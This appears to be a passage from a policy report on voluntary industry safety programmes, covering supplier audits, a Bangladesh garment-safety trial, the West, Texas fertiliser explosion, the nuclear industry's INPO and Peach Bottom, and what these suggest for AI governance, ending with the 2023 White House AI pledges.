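A certificate is weak evidence of cleaner production. Coglianese and Nash cite research finding that car assembly plants with environmental management systems did not have lower toxic emissions or fewer violations than plants without them. British facilities with such systems kept better records and trained workers more, but did not have fewer accidents. Other studies found larger emission cuts at certified American plants, and Coglianese and Nash think the evidence increasingly points to a positive association. However, plants that choose to certify may be improving anyway, and those that certify to keep a customer may do only the paperwork.

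The practice seems to spread further up the supply chain. *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action* (2010) estimated that Japanese facilities with ISO 14001 certificates were 40% more likely to assess their own suppliers' environmental performance. One buyer's demand could therefore affect firms it never deals with, although an assessment is only a first step in putting pressure on them.

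### Shared audits in the chemical industry

Together for Sustainability (TfS), a Brussels-based group of chemical companies and other large buyers, has its members share the results of supplier audits so that a supplier with fifty customers doesn't face fifty different audits. According to TfS's *Sustainable procurement* (2026), the group has 58 members, which together spend an estimated €500 billion a year on purchases. TfS takes its principles partly from Responsible Care, but applies them to its members' suppliers.

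The group checks suppliers in two ways. In an assessment, the ratings company EcoVadis scores a supplier on its environmental record, treatment of workers, ethics and purchasing, mainly from documents. In an audit, an independent auditor approved by TfS visits the site. The German chemical company WACKER, a member that also undergoes these checks, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that auditors examine working conditions, health and safety, environmental management and corporate ethics. WACKER shares the results with interested customers, so a supplier with a bad result could lose business with several of them at once.

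TfS's *Responsible procurement* reports 14,000 assessments and audits in 2024, though some may have covered the same supplier. Coverage can be high among a member's major suppliers. Evonik's *Together for Sustainability* reports that by the end of 2025 the company had checked about 86% of its major raw material suppliers through TfS or an equivalent scheme.

The group also reports that 65% of suppliers improved when reassessed in 2024 and 88% improved after audits, and that TfS documented improvements at 9,100 suppliers in 2025. These figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. A supplier that scores badly once will often score better the next time by chance, and any supplier can learn which answers score well. The figures show that many suppliers accept the checks, which is an achievement, but they are weak evidence that the checks made factories safer or cleaner.

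### An experiment with garment factories in Bangladesh

The best evidence that buyers can change suppliers' conduct comes from a randomised trial. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Bangladesh then passed a law requiring factories with at least 50 workers to have safety committees with equal numbers of managers and workers. Factory owners resisted, and the government took two more years to publish the detailed rules, then did little to enforce them.

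The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing buyers including Walmart, Gap and Target, decided to enforce the law itself. Its members accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. A factory that failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes lost the business of all 29 buyers, which suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

The Alliance let Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, randomise the order in which factories entered its committee programme. Her study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, published in 2024, covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The 41 factories in the treatment group entered first, and the other 43 entered after the study ended.

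Each treated factory sent two managers and two workers from its committee to two days of training. The committee then wrote a plan of required activities, and for six months the factory had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within two or three days of completing it. The Alliance followed up with calls and site visits, some of them unannounced, and a factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension. Boudreau's team visited separately at the start, after about five months and after about ten.

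Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them. Among the remaining 80, the programme raised compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations at the second visit. The clearest change was in what the committees did. About 56% of committees in treated factories had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the control group.

Safety also improved slightly. Treated factories scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index that included a spot check of the factory floor. In that check, their workers were more likely to be wearing protective equipment and using machines with guards. Visits to factory clinics were about 15% lower, although only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. Boudreau thinks workers probably became more willing to report minor injuries.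 She found no sign that the committees reduced wages, employment or productivity.

The programme did not speed up building repairs, which often cost a lot. As in Responsible Care, the practices that improved depended more on managers' attention than on expensive equipment.

At the last visit, three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance had persisted. The gain in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the control factories had improved too. Some of them may have been preparing for the programme, since managers generally knew it was coming.

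The trial also can't measure the full effect of buyers' pressure. Factories in both groups supplied Alliance members, had to fix their buildings and already had a safety committee, at least on paper, so comparing them shows only the added effect of intensively enforcing one more rule. No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so it provides no evidence about disasters like those that led to the law. Rana Plaza may also have made buyers unusually determined to enforce standards. The Alliance helped to fund the research but had no right to review it before it circulated.

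### When pressure changes conduct

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020), a study of the clothing company Gap, shows that the effect of a buyer's standards depends heavily on the penalty for violating them. It used audits from 2010 to 2019 at 1,366 of Gap's supplier factories in 33 countries. Gap deducted points for each violation and failed any factory whose score fell below a threshold. Factories just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their later audits probably comes from the failing grade itself.

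Until 2016, when a supplier's factory received a failing grade in an audit, Gap responded with advice, closer monitoring and a plan for fixing the violations. The grade had almost no effect on the factory's next audit. From mid-2016, Gap's purchasing managers also told failing suppliers that they could lose Gap's business, and Gap began dropping far more of the factories that failed repeatedly. After this change, a failing grade cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Independent audits by a programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation supported this result.

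The study shows that help alone achieved little, but Gap kept offering advice after 2016, so it doesn't show that threats work without help. The estimate also applies only to factories close to the pass mark, so it is uncertain how the worst factories would respond. Amengual and Distelhorst note that a factory far below the mark might feel more pressure to improve or might give up.

The threat was more effective against suppliers that depended on the buyer. Gap's long-standing suppliers, which had more to lose, improved more than newer ones, but only once penalties were in place. The Rotman School of Management, where Distelhorst teaches, reports that gains were also greater among suppliers in highly competitive markets. In the car industry, specialised plants were more likely to certify, possibly because they too depended on their buyers. They could not easily sell a seat assembly designed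 for one car maker to anyone else.

Concentrated buying power helps spread standards only if the buyers use it. The three American car makers were enormous customers, but the most Ford clearly threatened to do was take away a supplier's preferred status. Each of the 29 clothing buyers in Bangladesh was less dominant, but they had agreed to suspend business with a factory together, which made it much harder for a factory to replace one strict customer with another member of the group.

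Factories could still look for customers elsewhere. The Alliance and a parallel agreement among European buyers covered 60–70% of Bangladesh's garment sector, and the government was responsible for the rest. Boudreau's study doesn't follow the suspended factories, so it is unclear how many found buyers who had lower standards. An AI developer could similarly go elsewhere if one cloud host or large customer demanded safety tests and others did not.

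The checks must also be hard to cheat. Boudreau's team visited 36 treated factories that had already entered the programme and found that 13 committees had never carried out a risk assessment, though the Alliance's records showed that all 13 had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The buyers monitored these factories intensively, but were still wrong about a central requirement at more than a third of them.

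Bribery can also weaken checks by workers inside the factory. Before the programme began, worker representatives at 10% of the factories in the trial reported that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work. Gap limited one way of pressuring auditors by having a computer system calculate each grade after the auditor had left the factory, and by forbidding managers to lobby for a better one. These measures don't address false documents, and Amengual and Distelhorst warn that audits are poor at detecting some violations, such as interference with workers' right to form a union.

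Buyers can undermine their own standards too. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* compared factory audits with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer known for its attention to working conditions. The retailer dropped factories with poor records, but it did not give more orders to factories that improved. If anything, those whose standards worsened tended to receive more. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid being among the worst, but little reason to exceed the minimum.

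Some suppliers may want to comply but not know how. In Bangladesh, Boudreau divided factories by how often their managers held production meetings with workers, which she used as a sign of good management. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the other half, where workers' job satisfaction fell at first. Less careful firms may therefore be the least able to meet a buyer's requirements, even though they most need to improve.

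Teaching suppliers to run their factories better can help with part of this problem. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2015) studied more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries as Nike encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in serious labour violations, mainly on wages and working hours. Health and safety did not improve, so better general management was no substitute for requiring and checking specific safety practices.

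## The explosion at West, Texas, and chemical firms outside the programme

Unlike the garment factories and car-parts plants in the previous section, the West Fertilizer Company had no large customer that could demand safer practices. The family-owned company sold fertiliser, pesticides and fencing to farmers around West, Texas, a town of about 2,800 people. On April 17, 2013, its fertiliser building caught fire, and about 20 minutes later roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded.

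### The fire and the explosion

The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). It damaged more than 150 buildings beyond the site, including three schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex. The nearest school was about 550 feet away, and the death toll could have been much higher had the blast happened during school hours. The Board investigates chemical accidents for the federal government but, as The Texas Tribune (2016) noted, has no enforcement authority.

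Ammonium nitrate makes other materials burn more fiercely, and it can explode if it is heated and mixed with fuel. West Fertilizer kept it in plywood bins inside a wooden building, next to a room that held seed and twine. The building had no sprinklers or fire detection system. The Board concluded that the fire probably heated the pile while soot, molten asphalt from the roof and melted plastic from a conveyor contaminated it.

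The cause of the fire remains in dispute. When the Board reported in January 2016, law enforcement was still considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in an electric golf cart, and arson. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. If so, better wiring would not have prevented it. Whatever the cause, concrete bins and sprinklers might have stopped the fire from becoming an explosion.

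### An insurer and five sets of rules

Triangle Insurance came closest to making West change. It surveyed the site every year from 2006 to 2009. In 2007 it made ten recommendations, including one about a corroded 440-volt wire. About two months later, West reported that it had dealt with three of them. In 2009 Triangle's inspector wrote that, as far as he knew, West had not held a safety meeting since 2006. Triangle then refused to renew the policy.

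West bought cover from another insurer, U.S. Fire, which does not appear to have inspected the site. A lawyer for U.S. Fire told the Board that a policy worth only $1 million did not require much inspection. West had replaced a strict insurer with a lenient one, just as a supplier can replace a strict customer. Even Triangle's surveys had not covered the risk that the ammonium nitrate would explode.

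Government rules had gaps too. In the table, OSHA is the federal workplace safety agency, and CFATS stands for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards.

| Rules | Why they did not make West's ammonium nitrate safer |
|---|---|
| OSHA's standard for storing ammonium nitrate | It applied to West, but OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. It also allowed wooden bins if the owner treated the wood. |
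| OSHA's standard for highly hazardous processes | It did not list ammonium nitrate, and OSHA exempted dealers that sold mostly to end users, such as farmers. |
| The Environmental Protection Agency's risk management rule | It covered West's tanks of ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate. |
| CFATS | West held up to 60 times the amount that required a report, but never filed one. |
| Fire codes | Texas had no statewide code, and among counties only large ones and their neighbours could adopt one. Towns could adopt their own, but the town of West had not. |

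Many people in the industry did not know that OSHA's storage standard covered fertiliser, partly because its title mentions only explosives and blasting agents. In 1997 the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, wrongly told the Environmental Protection Agency that the standard applied only to sites that also handled explosives. The Board found no citations under the standard from 1999 until the explosion.

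When federal inspectors cited West for failing to refile its risk management plan for ammonia, and state inspectors cited it for lacking an air permit, it corrected both problems. Its employees also understood the dangers of ammonia better than those of ammonium nitrate. The Board attributes this to the federal rule, which covered only the ammonia. This suggests that West failed partly out of ignorance, and that an inspection of the ammonium nitrate might have helped. But ignorance can't explain why West left the corroded wire in place after Triangle had pointed it out.

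### Why the industry's reputation mattered little to West

West does not seem to have belonged to any voluntary safety programme. Responsible Care came with membership of the chemical manufacturers' association, and West was not a manufacturer. The fertiliser dealers' audit scheme started the year after the explosion. Triangle's 2009 survey found "no structured safety program" at the company, so if West belonged to some other programme, it had little effect.

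In King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. West Fertilizer was small and little known, and chemicals were only part of a business that included farm supplies and, through a sister company, grain. It therefore looked much like the firms that did not join.

Gunningham (1994) explains in *Policing Pollution* why large and small chemical firms have different interests. A multinational depends on its image, and the public can easily link it to an accident at one of its plants. It also shares the blame for other companies' accidents, whereas a small firm bears little of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

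A programme can also cover most of an industry's output but miss many of the places where accidents happen. Gunningham reports that in Australia, the association that ran Responsible Care covered 85% of its own sector by volume, but only about 40% of the whole chemical industry.

Nash suggests that industries made up of small, varied firms are less likely to develop codes at all. Pressure on members can also drive firms out, and some American members reportedly resigned from the chemical association when it pressed them to improve.

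West had little to gain from a better reputation for the industry. Its customers were local farmers, who presumably cared more about price and distance than about the public's opinion of chemical companies. As a family firm, it also did not have to worry about the falls in share prices that Barnett and King measured after other companies' accidents. In terms of the invented example from the first section, a programme's badge would be worth almost nothing to West, so it would join only if compliance was nearly free.

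West Fertilizer could not pay for the harm it caused. Insured losses were about $230 million, but its liability policy covered only $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy. Texas required operators of amusement rides to carry $1.5 million of liability insurance and have an insurer inspect each ride every year, but it required no liability insurance for storing ammonium nitrate. An AI developer with few assets and no well-known brand would have a similarly weak incentive to prevent harm, because its owners could not lose much more than the company itself.

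### The dealers' audits and the manufacturers' terms

The Fertilizer Institute and the Agricultural Retailers Association started ResponsibleAg in 2014 as an audit scheme for fertiliser dealers. An auditor visits each participating site every three years with a checklist of more than 320 questions based on federal requirements. The site receives a list of problems and a recommended timetable for fixing them, and it gets its certificate only after the auditor confirms the fixes. Each year, other auditors recheck a random sample of sites.

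These checks are stricter than those in the early years of Responsible Care, when members rated themselves. ResponsibleAg also tells dealers which laws apply to them, which addresses a problem that West clearly had. But it mostly asks them to obey existing law, and a dealer that does not want an auditor on its site can choose not to join.

Manufacturers could have pressed those dealers to get certified. Only two companies, CF Industries and El Dorado Chemical, made fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in the United States, and ResponsibleAg lets suppliers see which sites have earned a certificate. If both companies had sold only to certified sites, a dealer without a certificate would have had few other sources of ammonium nitrate.

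There is no sign that either company did this. From the end of 2014, CF Industries would sell only to customers that returned a signed letter. In it, senior officials at the buyer and at the delivery site certified that they met 17 conditions, such as following OSHA's storage standard and keeping an emergency plan, or were legally exempt from them. The Board thought the letter could provide reasonable assurance that customers were following the rules.

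The letter probably did some good, because it forced dealers to learn about a standard many did not know. But it is only a promise. In Bangladesh, factories falsely reported risk assessments even though buyers were monitoring them closely, so a dealer might well sign a letter that it expected nobody to check.

El Dorado sent its customers safety guidance and repaired or replaced wooden bins at its own retail sites, but the Board found no certification process at the company. The Board recommended only that El Dorado "encourage" its customers to audit themselves, perhaps through ResponsibleAg. A dealer that refused to sign CF Industries' letter could therefore try to buy from El Dorado, a broker or an importer. West had bought fertiliser through a broker and received imported ammonium nitrate.

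ResponsibleAg publishes an annual count of registered sites and completed assessments, but it is hard to say how many dealers remain outside the scheme because the total number of dealers is uncertain. In March 2014, federal records listed 1,351 facilities that stored ammonium nitrate above the reporting thresholds, and just over half of them, about 700, kept it for farm supply or fertiliser mixing. These records depended on firms reporting themselves, which the firm at West had not done, so the dealers least likely to join a voluntary scheme may also be the hardest to count.

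### When a voluntary practice becomes law

Laws can extend a programme's practices to firms that never joined it. On von Knebel's figures, the law had come to require about three quarters of Responsible Care's content by 2000, so a firm outside the programme had a legal duty to do much of what members had promised. The figures do not show how many firms obeyed, or how much of the legal change Responsible Care caused, since legislators had their own reasons to act after Bhopal.

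CFATS, which drew on the chemical association's Security Code, is a clearer case of a voluntary practice becoming law. From 2007, any facility with more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then identified the high-risk sites, which had to assess their vulnerabilities, write a security plan and accept an inspection. By September 2015, the department had received more than 50,000 reports and was regulating 3,182 high-risk facilities, of which it had inspected 2,607.

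The explosion at West shows the weakness of this system. The department did not know that the company had ammonium nitrate until the explosion, six years after the rules took effect. It did not cite the company afterwards for failing to report. CFATS dealt with terrorism rather than accidents, but the Board thought that an inspector might have noticed how the company stored the chemical.

Texas responded faster than the federal government. From June 2014, sellers of ammonium nitrate had to file the CFATS report before the state would issue or renew their sales certificates. State inspectors also had to check that sellers kept the chemical at least 30 feet from anything combustible, and the state could revoke the certificate of any seller that did not. A 2015 law let the state fire marshal inspect the sites and required owners to correct hazards within ten days.

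Much of the danger remained in October 2015, when Texas had 40 facilities storing large amounts of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. Nineteen of them were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. Only nine were in places with a fire code.

In July 2015, OSHA narrowed the retailer exemption that had kept West outside its standard for hazardous processes. The industry estimated that the change would bring more than 3,800 sites under the standard because of the ammonia they stored. A federal appeals court struck down the change in September 2016, ruling that OSHA should have gone through formal rulemaking. The Board had made 19 recommendations to federal agencies, Texas bodies, El Dorado and others. Its web page *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016) still listed all 19 as open in January 2017.

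### The lapse of the federal security rules

The legal authority for CFATS expired on July 28, 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to renew it for two years, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, said in its *CFATS Announcement* that it could no longer inspect sites, require reports or make facilities carry out their security plans.

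The rules had covered more than 3,000 high-risk facilities. About 100 inspectors moved to a separate voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA was planning to strengthen the physical and cybersecurity standards when its authority ran out.

Chemical companies wanted the rules back. In December 2023, Inside EPA's *Industry Sees Interest In Congress For CFATS Renewal But Hurdles Remain* reported the American Chemistry Council's complaint that Congress had left companies "to basically go it alone". The Fertilizer Institute has also called for renewal, in an interview with RFD-TV. One likely reason is that the council's members must follow its Security Code with or without the law, while competitors outside the council need not. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical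 Security* notes that facilities may maintain their security measures but no longer have to.

CISA was still not enforcing the rules in February 2024, according to *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024), by the law firm Williams Mullen, and Congress does not appear to have renewed them since. This may have weakened the Texas certificate rule, which relied on a federal report that CISA no longer requires.

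### Which routes reached firms like West

The practices took very different amounts of time to reach dealers, and they did not all reach the unwilling ones.

| Route | Time taken | Effect on a dealer that would not volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Security Code, then CFATS | About six years from code to law | Had to report, but might go unnoticed; no federal duty since July 2023 |
| ResponsibleAg | 11 months after the explosion | None, unless a supplier or insurer demands a certificate |
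| Texas storage rules | 14 months after the explosion | Had to accept state inspection or stop selling ammonium nitrate in Texas |
| CF Industries' letter | 20 months after the explosion | Had to sign or find another source |

The Texas rules did the most to reach unwilling dealers, because they combined a legal duty with an inspection and the threat of losing the right to sell. The two manufacturers could have had the same effect nationwide by requiring dealers to hold ResponsibleAg certificates, but only if both did so, and importers could still have undercut them.

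The three faster measures all followed a disaster, and earlier warnings had not been enough. A ship carrying ammonium nitrate exploded at Texas City in 1947 and killed about 500 people. In 2009, a fire at a fertiliser plant in Bryan, Texas, led to the evacuation of more than 80,000 people. By then, Responsible Care had been running in the United States for 20 years. The large companies behind it had good reason to fear an accident at a firm like the one in West, but they had no way to make such a firm join.

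## Nuclear plant operators, who could punish one another

American nuclear utilities have gone much further than chemical companies in policing one another. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects the plants, grades them and shows the grades to all the utilities' chief executives.

### Why one accident threatened every plant

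In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. Until then, American reactors had run for a combined 400 years without a major accident. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former nuclear executive, reports 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence after the accident. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, on the advice of a panel President Carter had appointed.

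Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote Walter McCarthy of Detroit Edison telling his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Because electricity has other sources, a government can close every nuclear plant without causing permanent blackouts. Germany decided to close all of its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments consider too important to shut down.

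Operators also had to help pay for one another's accidents. Reddy notes in a blog post on insurance and liability for AI that the Price-Anderson Act made every licensed operator liable for extra premiums after a major accident at any plant. A nuclear utility could also lose the use of a whole plant, whereas chemical companies had lost a little of their market value after one another's accidents.

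### Grades that only chief executives saw

INPO's board is made up of chief executives of nuclear utilities. Its founders considered a board of outsiders but feared that the utilities would not accept its authority. About every two years, a team of around 20 people, some of them INPO's own inspectors and others on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each plant. The team assesses how well the staff know their jobs, the condition of the equipment, the procedures and the quality of management. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

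At first, INPO sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. The chief executives worried about the risks of such candid documents, and the inspectors softened their language. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said this made discussions more open.

However, INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's grade, by name, in a closed meeting once a year. One executive recalled that seeing the ranking "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the system "management by embarrassment". Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance was compulsory and that executives with poor plants had to explain to their peers how they would improve. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less clear about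 some of its coal plants.

Poor grades also cost owners money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, charges less to insure well-rated plants. It expects owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. INPO cannot close a plant, but it can report serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency with that power.

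A utility could not easily leave INPO, because leaving would put its insurance at risk and probably attract the NRC's attention. A firm that quit Responsible Care lost little more than the right to call itself a member.

The secrecy made inspectors more candid, but it means the public cannot read their reports or check whether they were strict enough. The industry also pays for the inspections.

### Rising pressure on Peach Bottom

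Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how INPO could increase the pressure on a poor performer and how long a company could resist. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out this history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining, and raised concerns about supervision and accountability with the company's two top executives. INPO returned a year later, sooner than normal. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. After managers reacted defensively, INPO sent a special letter. In April 1986, Pate met the two executives privately in Philadelphia. The NRC's leaders gave the company similar warnings that year. By October, the plant had improved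 only to a 4.

Meanwhile, operators were sleeping in the control room. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to help make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's management and, when nothing changed, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

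INPO then put more pressure on the company's leaders. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5.

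In December, the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation until Pate insisted. Witnesses had described rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In a letter to the board dated January 11, 1988, Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but appeared to have held nobody at headquarters accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29 and resigned on February 3, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

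Taylor and Wolak report that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement and that their successors carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million.

Judging by the dates, INPO needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom, though people in the industry often cite the case as proof of INPO's power. More than two years of inspections, letters and private meetings produced only a slight improvement, and it was the engineers who exposed the sleeping operators. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC closed the plant. By then the company was losing money and needed permission to reopen. INPO's main contribution was to trace the problem to headquarters and make sure that the board, the insurer and the regulator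 all knew about it.

### How much INPO improved the plants

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. A plant's capacity factor is its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The average rose from about 60% in the year after Three Mile Island to almost 91% in 2010.

Capacity factors measure how much a plant runs, which is only indirectly related to safety. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used a more relevant measure, the risk of an unplanned outage. Most of these outages begin with an emergency reactor shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. The risk fell after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. The spread of good practice to the worst plants could explain this, but plants with unusually bad records would probably have moved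 towards the average anyway.

The accident record also suggests that plants became safer. The industry had one major accident in roughly its first 400 reactor-years. About 100 reactors have since run for some four decades, or around 4,000 reactor-years, without another. At the earlier rate, they would have had about ten. However, one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC changed its own oversight at about the same time. In 1988, for example, the NRC began requiring plants to assess what could go wrong and how likely it was. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that found benefits from these assessments.

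Economic changes also gave owners reasons to run their plants better. Under a 1988 agreement in California, Pacific Gas and Electric received a fixed price for power from its Diablo Canyon plant. The price was well above the cost of running the plant, so the company earned more when the plant ran more. Wholesale electricity markets later had a similar effect elsewhere. Taylor and Wolak also note that the number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, as firms that ran several plants took over others and standardised their procedures.

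Some of the increase in capacity factors may even have come from practices that made plants less safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* points out that capacity factors rose from about 80% to 90% soon after a 1996 NRC rule led plants to do more maintenance while their reactors were running. This avoids a shutdown, but a safety system that workers have taken apart can't be used in an accident.

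The best evidence for INPO's effectiveness comes from modelling and from people who know its work. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has used the industry's safety culture to justify cutting inspections, so the NRC has a reason to praise INPO. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has established by how much.

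### What nuclear power and aviation suggest for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that voluntary programmes can play an important part in making frontier AI safer. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry groups key to better safety. From these they derive five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. They think AI companies already have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, which they consider an important condition for success. They also want programmes that don't burden firms excessively.

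One of the groups they address is the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. In a brief on reporting and responding to incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also looks to aviation and nuclear power for ways to organise such sharing. But exchanging information was only part of INPO's work, and at Peach Bottom the company already knew plenty about its problems but lacked the will to fix them.

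INPO was founded only after a meltdown, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. American aviation offers a more hopeful precedent. Its leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential unless the government made them safer. AI companies might also campaign for regulation if they were losing customers to distrust. Even in aviation, however, standards rose sharply only after later disasters, such as a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

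AI companies could copy much of INPO's design, but the conditions around it would be harder to reproduce. At a Hoover Institution seminar, Ellis attributed INPO's success to five features: direct contact with chief executives, a single mandate, a system of inspections and advisers, frequent accountability, and independence from any one company.

Utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a company in Michigan lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania. Frontier developers compete directly, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Google DeepMind would see a rival's secrets. Participants in the Hoover seminar saw competition and trade secrets as obstacles to creating a version of INPO for finance. RAND studied security rules in nuclear power, chemicals and other industries, and it also doubts that self-regulation is adequate when AI companies face competitive pressure.

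INPO survived the arrival of wholesale electricity markets, so competition doesn't necessarily destroy a programme like this. But Taylor and Wolak warn that competition can make unsafe decisions more tempting. In the summer of 2011, power prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. An owner could make a very large profit by postponing a shutdown that safety required. Such prices are rare, whereas an AI developer may at any time feel pressure to release a model before its rivals do.

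American AI developers also don't need a licence comparable to a nuclear plant's to train or release a model. Peach Bottom's owner needed the NRC's permission to reopen, which gave it a strong reason to heed INPO's criticism. An AI version of INPO, such as the standards body proposed in 2026, would have to rely more on insurers, customers and embarrassment without a regulator that can stop a company from operating.

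Nuclear operators also agree that they are trying to prevent meltdowns, and INPO can count emergency shutdowns as warnings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends aviation's compulsory incident reports as a model for AI but notes that people disagree more about what AI evaluations should measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. AI capabilities also change quickly, so a test can soon be out of date. These problems would make it hard to give developers grades that their rivals accepted as fair.

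It is also less clear that a serious accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. Governments might respond by restricting all of them, but the careless company's customers might just move to its competitors.

The chief executives of the frontier AI developers could all meet in one room, but new companies can join an industry without sharing its habits, as is now happening in nuclear power. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Many of these firms have never built a reactor and may see INPO as more bureaucracy. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, so newcomers that stay out of INPO could end up with less oversight from both the industry and the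 regulator.

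## The 2023 White House pledges and the companies that joined later

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight public promises to the White House about the safety of their models. Unlike the nuclear operators, the companies had no inspectors, grades or shared insurer to hold them to these promises. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies.

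### Eight promises and sixteen companies

The first seven companies to make the pledges were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups their promises under safety, security and trust.

On safety, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws. They would test whether a model could help people with weapons or hacking, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased, among other risks. They also promised to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments.

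For security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws, for example with bug bounties. The four promises about trust were to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on new models, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep all eight promises until regulations covered the same issues.

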